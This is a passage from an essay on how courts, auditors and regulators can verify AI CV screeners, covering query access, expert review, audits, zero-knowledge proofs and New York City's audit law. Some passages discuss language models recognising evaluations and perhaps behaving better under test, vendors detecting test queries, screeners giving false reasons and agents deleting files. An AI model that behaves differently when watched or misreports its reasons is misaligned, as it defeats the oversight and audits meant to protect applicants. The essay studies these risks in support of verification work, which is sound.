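An explanation tells a rejected applicant what the employer believes or wants her to believe. To challenge it, she needs a way to check whether it is true. Stewart bases this argument on the same 168 disputes, in which claimants with evidence about the system nearly always won. Detailed explanations seemed to make no difference. Among claimants who had evidence, those who received a detailed explanation won 34 of 36 cases, and those who received none won 33 of 35. All four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no other evidence lost. Four cases prove very little, but it makes sense that an explanation nobody can test would not persuade a judge.

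Stewart would give people a right to query the system before they sue. A rejected job applicant would have 30 days to ask for access, and could then submit up to 50 altered copies of her application to the version of the system that rejected her. If a change reversed the result or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, the employer would have to justify the difference. If the employer had not kept that version of the system, the presumption would favour her.

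In Stewart's invented example, Maria is 58 and scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. Moving her graduation from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises the original score to 0.58. The employer would have a lot to explain, but Maria's tests should have been better designed. The new name changes her apparent sex and ethnicity together, so she can't tell which one affected the score. The new graduation date may put her degree after some of her jobs.

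Query access can prove how one version of the system responds to chosen changes without exposing the vendor's weights. It is also cheap. If 4% of the 1,500 rejected applicants used all 50 queries, the 3,000 runs would cost £30 at a penny each. Most of the expense would come from building the interface and keeping old versions available.

Fifty queries are enough only when the system gives stable answers. Suppose a language model passes the applicant's CV 40 times in 100, and she runs it 25 times under each name. The difference between the two pass rates would have a standard error of

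√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/25 + 1/25)) = 0.14

so the name would have to change her chances by about 27 percentage points before she could rule out luck. For a claim about a whole group, 50 queries would be almost useless. In the earlier paired test the name changed the result for 7% of CVs, so 25 pairs would contain about two such cases. An expert with a larger allowance would have to do that work.

### A confidential expert

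A protective order can let an expert examine the model and the data and report only the conclusions. This is the most informative check short of full disclosure. The expert can choose the tests, compare the results with the employer's logs, and confirm that the version they are examining is the one that made the decision. American federal judges can appoint their own expert, though they rarely do. In the British discrimination case *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979), the House of Lords held that confidentiality alone did not excuse an employer from disclosing staff reports, and that the tribunal should read the reports itself to decide whether a fair hearing required disclosure. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise told companies to take their trade-secret objections to a court or regulator.

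Conditions on access can prevent a meaningful review of the evidence. TrueAllele's maker offered Pickett's expert a review in the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and no internet access. Breaking these terms would have led to an automatic $1 million penalty. The court found the terms so burdensome that they made meaningful review impossible.

Partial access can fail too. Houston's school district used a vendor's secret formula to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw some of the code under a protective order but could not reproduce any scores, because each one depended on data about all the other teachers. In 2017 a federal judge suggested that the remedy was to drop the policy rather than disclose the trade secrets. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. A CV screener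 that ranks applicants against each other raises the same problem.

Cost is the main obstacle in a small case. Sixty hours of the expert's time at £250 an hour comes to £15,000, four times what the screener saved in recruiters' time and possibly more than the claimant could win. Several claimants could share one report if the same version of the screener rejected them. If the screener is a large language model, the expert cannot certify that it is free of bias by reading its weights, so the report would mostly describe how the model behaved in tests.

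### Independent audits

An employer or vendor can commission an audit before anyone sues, and some laws, such as New York City's, require one. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of Pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with computer games. Researchers from Northeastern University examined the company's code and data and confirmed that it checked its models against the four-fifths benchmark, as it said it did. The audit was useful evidence about the company's fairness checks, but not about whether the games predicted good work. A court that followed *Pickett* would also want to know that Pymetrics paid for the audit with a grant of roughly $100,000 and that four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company.

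An auditor may be able to check an AI system's decisions without examining the model itself. Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment-benefit fraud, and for nearly two years it did so without any human involvement. The state's Auditor General reviewed more than 22,000 of its fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. A federal appeals court relied on that figure when it assessed whether the process had been fair. An auditor could check a CV screener similarly by having independent recruiters read a random sample of rejected CVs without seeing the scores, although a good candidate is harder to define than fraud.

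An audit can prove only what an independent person found when testing one version of a system on one set of cases. This is a serious limit for products built on large language models, because vendors may replace the model several times between annual audits. The employer should ask for the auditor's full terms, the version number and the raw results, because without them it can prove only that an audit took place.

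### Cryptographic proofs

In principle, a vendor could use cryptography to prove facts about a secret model without anyone having to trust an expert. Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed this for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model. The commitment reveals nothing useful about the model, but it will not match any other model the vendor later substitutes. After a decision, the vendor produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed model gives this output for this input without seeing the model's weights.

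The proof would show which model rejected the claimant, provided the vendor published the commitment before the decision. It would not show that the model was fair. It also would not show that the CV in the proof was the one she sent, so she would need a matching record of her application.

The main difficulty is the size of the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a method that could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. That is practical for a single disputed decision. The 6,000 runs of the employer's paired test would take about 1,500 hours, or £3,000 at £2 an hour for the processor, compared with £60 without proofs. These figures are two years old, and proving may have become faster since, but the leading commercial models are probably many times larger, and the work grows with the size of the model. The proof also covers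 a version of the model with rounded arithmetic, and the rounding could change a borderline result.

Other proofs concern fairness. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) can certify to a customer that a small neural network would give the same decision to similar people, including those who differ only in a sensitive characteristic. To show fairness between groups, a vendor could prove that its committed model has an impact ratio above 0.8 on a certain dataset. Even a valid proof could be worthless as evidence if the vendor picked the dataset, so a court or regulator should choose the cases or confirm that they are real applications.

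For most lawsuits, combining a published commitment with expert review would be cheaper and work nearly as well. The vendor publishes the commitment and keeps the model, and a confidential expert checks that the model matches the commitment before running the tests. The parties have to trust the expert, as courts already do, but they avoid paying for thousands of proofs.

### Whether test results carry over to real use

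Even an honest test by an outsider can mislead if the people tested differ from those who apply. Suppose an AI screener passes 32% of applicants without a career break and 12% of those with one, whatever their sex. An auditor tests it on a group in which 10% of the men and 20% of the women have taken a break. The employer then advertises a part-time post, and 60% of the women who apply have taken a career break.

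| | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 30% | 28% | 0.93 |
| Part-time post | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |

The audit was accurate and the model did not change, but the employer now has a large gap to justify. It can guard against this by publishing, or at least keeping, separate results for people with and without a break. Anyone with these results can then recalculate the ratio for a new group of applicants. The employer should still count who passes in each hiring round.

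A second problem is that language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test and real-world transcripts and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since. An employer with the burden of proof has to consider that a model might discriminate less when it detects a test, although the experiment did not show this. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment gives a related reason for caution, because bias returned once the task looked realistic.

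A vendor could also cheat by detecting test queries and handling them differently, as some carmakers did on emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests, using changes the vendor does not expect.

A paired test on real CVs is harder for a model to recognise as a test than most, because the model processes each CV separately. Inconsistent details make it easier to recognise, for example if a CV with the name Michael mentions captaining a women's hockey team. The tester should therefore make each altered CV believable and send it through the same system as live applications, marked so that no recruiter acts on it.

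Rerunning unchanged CVs also helps check whether the vendor's test interface matches the live system. Suppose reruns through the live system change the results of about 40 of the 2,000 CVs, which is ordinary randomness, but reruns through the test interface change 200. The interface is then not testing the system that applicants face, and neither side should rely on its results until the vendor has explained the difference. If both change about 40, the test is more credible, though a model could still handle ordinary CVs the same way in both places and process only the altered ones more carefully.

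## Whether the law makes AI behaviour easier to verify

Most of these checks work only if somebody has kept the version of the system that made the decision and can run it again. Discrimination law seldom requires this directly, but it may give employers a reason to arrange it, because an employer with no evidence about its CV screener can lose a case it should have won. If enough employers insisted on systems they could test, vendors would have a reason to build them.

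### The argument for useful pressure

The argument is that a deployer with the burden of proof will find its case harder to prove if nobody can rerun or examine the system. Deployers should therefore prefer systems they can test and be willing to pay more for them. Vendors would then offer saved versions, full logs and test access to attract these buyers.

Kim and Eisler support the argument by comparing software with managers. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women. Thousands of managers had made their own pay and promotion decisions, and the women could not identify a common way the managers had made them. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an expert with access can change one input and run it again. The judge in *Mobley* described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" when she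 preliminarily allowed the collective age claim.

Kim and Eisler also argue that an algorithm is "flat" because it has one set of weights, whereas a manager's decision mixes stated criteria with mood, habit, office culture and unconscious bias. An expert can measure a gap in a model's results without understanding the model, so opacity does not protect the employer at that stage. Opacity hurts the employer later, when the employer has to show that the practice is job related. Kim and Eisler conclude that the law rewards deployers for choosing interpretable models.

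That conclusion seems too strong, because an employer can use a criterion study to prove that scores predict job performance without knowing how the model produces them. The law therefore rewards systems that people can test from outside, which vendors can supply much more cheaply than models whose internal workings people can read.

Kim and Eisler defend the claim about consistency by arguing that although language models can give different answers to the same question, the pattern across many answers stays stable. They cite an experiment with about 361,000 CVs in which differences by race and sex were consistent. Their argument is good for one version of a model with fixed instructions. But vendors replace models, recruiters override them, and the bias that Karvonen and Marks measured depended on details such as the company's description of its culture. The employer has to preserve the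 whole set-up if it wants the consistency to help anyone later.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, had made a more conditional version of the argument. They accepted that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but argued that an expert can run it and examine the data and choices that went into it. If the expert has access to both the program that scores applicants and the program that trains it, they said, the expert can work out how much of a gap in hiring comes from the outcome the developer chose to predict, how much from the inputs, and how much from real differences between the groups. If a firm trained its model to predict salespeople's revenue, for example, a claimant can ask whether revenue was a reasonable choice, whereas a manager who picked the applicants himself may not know what he was looking for.

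Kleinberg and colleagues thought these benefits depended on new rules requiring organisations to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warned that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. American federal law still has no general duty of this kind. The technology has also changed since 2019. An employer that screens CVs with a general-purpose language model did not choose an outcome for the model to predict, so the instructions the employer wrote are the most informative record of its choices.

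### When testing is worth the money

The argument assumes that employers fear losing enough to pay for tests. In an invented example, an employer that has never tested its screener loses half of the cases that reach the evidence stage, and each loss costs it £200,000. A test costs £1,000 and has a 40% chance of finding a problem that costs £10,000 to fix, so testing and fixing cost £5,000 on average. After testing and fixing any problem, the employer would lose only one case in ten. Under a lenient standard that accepts any plausible business reason, it would lose one in ten even without testing.

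| Chance that a claim gets as far as evidence | Never tests, strict standard | Never tests, lenient standard | Tests and fixes, either standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £1,000 | £200 | £5,200 |
| 10% | £10,000 | £2,000 | £7,000 |

Under the strict standard, testing saves money once the chance of such a claim passes about 6%. Under the lenient standard it never does.

For most employers, the chance of a successful lawsuit is probably low. Kim and Eisler concede that there has been no wave of successful lawsuits over algorithms, and blame a lack of information. Many applicants do not know that software screened them. Those who suspect it cannot see which program did what, or how other applicants fared.

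The cases that do start often end before a court considers justification. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants, a rule crude enough to expose without a validation study. The Uber Eats courier's case also settled, and *Mobley* is still pending. Settlements put some financial pressure on other employers, but those employers can't learn from them what evidence would have been good enough. An employer that expects to settle also has less reason to collect evidence.

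The June 2026 opinion would move federal agencies close to the lenient column of the table. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported in August that lawyers and consultants still advised employers to validate their selection tools, partly because of state law. New York and New Jersey had recently expanded liability for disparate impact, and Illinois and Maryland had written it into statute. Some of these advisers sell compliance services, but they are right about state law. A company that hires nationwide may find it simpler to test one screener to the strictest state's standard than to run several.

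The table also leaves out the possibility that a test makes a claim more likely. If the employer finds a gap and records it, a claimant may obtain the record, so an employer that expects bad results may prefer not to measure.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by race and sex every year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates.

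For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for these documents in October and November 2023. They searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The employers were a random sample from a list mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships.

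| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, and the students, who did not submit applications, would have missed notices sent only to applicants. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides other conclusions, so two employers can use the same model and have different duties. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to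 them.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told interviewers for a companion study that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that mark. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The most likely explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, although the study could not prove this.

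Withholding a bad result can be rational. New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing the result could help claimants bring a larger case under federal law. No federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish. Fear of a discrimination claim does influence employers, but in New York it appears to have discouraged some from letting outsiders see the evidence.

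The law may also have made hiring harder to verify. One company told the researchers that it complied by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. An employer can also escape the law by giving its managers' impressions more weight than the score. Both responses rely more on managers' judgment, which is harder to test than a model if Kim and Eisler are right.

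DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by New York State's comptroller of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

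The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale reports that the department has since gained money and staff, and expects it to enforce the city's laws more aggressively. Such a law may therefore do more than the first two years suggest, but those years do not support the hope that employers will measure and publish merely because a law requires it.

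### Testers, reports and audit rights

Kim and Eisler think the existing law is good enough and that claimants mainly lack information. They propose three remedies, each of which would make someone more likely to detect a gap.

One proposal would let testers sue over algorithms. In American housing cases, testers, who apply for a flat only to check for discrimination, have been able to sue since *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). To test a CV screener, they would send invented applications that differ in one respect. In 2020 a federal court held that researchers who create fictitious profiles for such tests do not violate the main federal computer-crime statute just because a website's terms forbid them.

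Testers could easily expose a crude rule like iTutorGroup's. Detecting subtler preferences would take far more applications. In the earlier paired test, the screener preferred male names by two percentage points, and the name changed the result for 7% of CVs. For an 80% chance of detecting that preference, testers would need to send about 1,400 pairs, or 2,800 invented applications, to an employer that received 2,000 real ones. They could spread the pairs across many employers that use the same vendor's model, but then each employer could argue that its own settings were different. Like other paired tests, these would also be little help with indirect discrimination.

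The second remedy is for employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their outcomes by group. A rejected applicant would then have the figures of 300 and 200 without a lawsuit. Kim and Eisler modelled this on the EEO-1 report, in which private employers with 100 or more staff have told the EEOC each year how many people of each race and sex they employ in each type of job.

That model has not lasted. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1, which dates from 1966, and five similar reports. It argued that the reports require employers to classify people by race even when no discrimination is suspected, and may encourage employers to discriminate against people who do not belong to a minority. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the agency voted 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement for companies. The change affects tens of thousands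 of companies, according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against, warned: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Andrea Lucas, the agency's chair, correctly replies that it can still subpoena such figures during an investigation. But NPR reports that investigators used the data to decide where to look, so a subpoena is little help if nobody already suspects the employer.

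The EEO-1 would have revealed little about a CV screener because it counted employees, not applicants, so the employer's 300 and 200 applicants would never have appeared in it. One of the other reports came closer, because it required certain apprenticeship programmes to count applicants by race and sex. The vote matters more for Kim and Eisler's proposal, because an agency that considers workforce totals constitutionally suspect is unlikely to ask employers for pass rates by race, though a state still could.

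The third remedy would give regulators a right to demand results for each group without asking for source code. This avoids most disputes over trade secrets and also covers employers that no applicant suspects. But New York's department already had 32 published audits and missed most of the potential problems in them, so a right to evidence is of limited use to a regulator without the staff or the will to examine it.

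None of these remedies stops an employer from avoiding tests that might hurt it. One answer is a safe harbour, a rule that a deployer's own tests cannot be used against it. This would make testing safer for deployers but would deprive claimants of some of the best evidence. A narrower rule could protect only employers that fix the gap they find. Courts can also discourage employers from avoiding tests by drawing an adverse inference from a failure to test. In the invented example, if an employer that hadn't tested lost 90% of its cases instead of half, testing would save money once the chance of a claim passed about 3%.

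### What these tests do not measure

Discrimination law mainly makes it easier to verify how a system's recorded decisions differ between groups. CV screening suits this kind of check because the screener processes thousands of similar cases, each ends in a pass or a rejection, and anyone with the data can count the outcomes.

Much of what AI systems do produces no results that are so easy to count. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) studies bias in everyday activities, noting that prominent audits examine high-stakes settings such as hiring and that regulation also concentrates on specified uses. An AI agent that drafts replies to tenants may be warmer to some than to others, but it produces no pass rate, and few tenants would compare what they received.

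The law also leaves a gap in verifying honesty. A screener could write false reasons for every rejection and still treat men and women alike. If the employer defends itself with pass rates and a paired test, nobody has to examine the reasons. The rules on explaining automated decisions and credit refusals do require accurate reasons, but they concern one decision at a time and would not reveal whether a system misleads its users about other things.

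Discrimination claims also concern past decisions, while many worries about AI concern situations that have not arisen yet. A test can find a common fault much more easily than a rare one. Suppose an AI agent deletes a file it should have kept in one task out of 10,000. The chance that a test of 2,000 tasks misses this completely is

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 = 0.82

If a system deletes no files in 2,000 test tasks, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would delete 1,500 files over a million tasks. This calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which nobody can assume about a new situation.

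The records that a discrimination defence requires would still help people verify AI behaviour. Anyone who suspects that a model deceived its users needs the version they used and a log of what it received and wrote. Rerunning a case with one fact changed can show whether the model's stated reason was real, which is a limited test of honesty. If vendors keep old versions for employers' lawyers, safety researchers could examine them for other faults with the vendors' permission.

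The tests transfer less well. Others can repeat the audit in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), because its published scripts produce every figure from public data with a fixed random seed. But when the researchers tuned the audit's threshold for flagging bias on one dataset, it worked poorly on another, and they recommend resetting it for each deployment. If a bias test needs adjusting between one hiring system and the next, its result is weak evidence of how a model will behave in an entirely different task.

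Legal pressure could even distract vendors from faults that no customer measures. If a vendor's customers all run the same name-swapping test, the vendor has a strong reason to pass it and much less reason to work on those faults.

### Proof before use or after a complaint

Some laws require evidence before anybody complains. Once its postponed duties take effect, the AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to document their tests before selling the systems. California's privacy rules require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data beforehand, though Kim and Eisler point out that the state's privacy agency receives only summaries and executives' statements. Neither the California rules nor the AI Act's impact assessments require regular reports of outcomes by group. New York City's law also partly requires evidence in advance, because it forbids the use of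 an unaudited tool.

A large advantage of requiring proof before use is that it does not depend on a rejected applicant suspecting anything. The employer or vendor has to test the system while that version is still running, so the evidence exists if a dispute arises. A legislator can also require tests of properties that no one is likely to sue over, such as whether an agent reports its mistakes. A rejected woman can sue over a gap in pass rates, but nobody has an equivalent claim over the possibility that a model might behave badly in a new situation.

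A tool that nobody has used has no real outcomes to examine. New York's rules generally require auditors to use historical data, which for a new tool may have to come from other employers with different applicants.

When a deployer offers proof before use, there is also no opposing party to challenge it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that New York's rules leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor whom the employer pays can make each of those choices in the employer's favour. In a lawsuit, the claimant's expert would challenge those choices.

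The two approaches therefore work better together. A duty to test each version before use and to keep a copy would create the evidence that claimants now lack. The burden of proof would then give the employer a reason to commission a test that could withstand a hostile expert's scrutiny, rather than the cheapest one that satisfies the rule.

The duty still needs enforcement. In the invented example with a 1% chance of a claim, testing costs the employer £4,200 more than not testing. A £50,000 fine for failing to test would outweigh that only if the employer expected more than an 8% chance of detection. New York's maximum fines are much larger, but employers there had little reason to expect detection, because the city found one problem where the comptroller's staff found 17.
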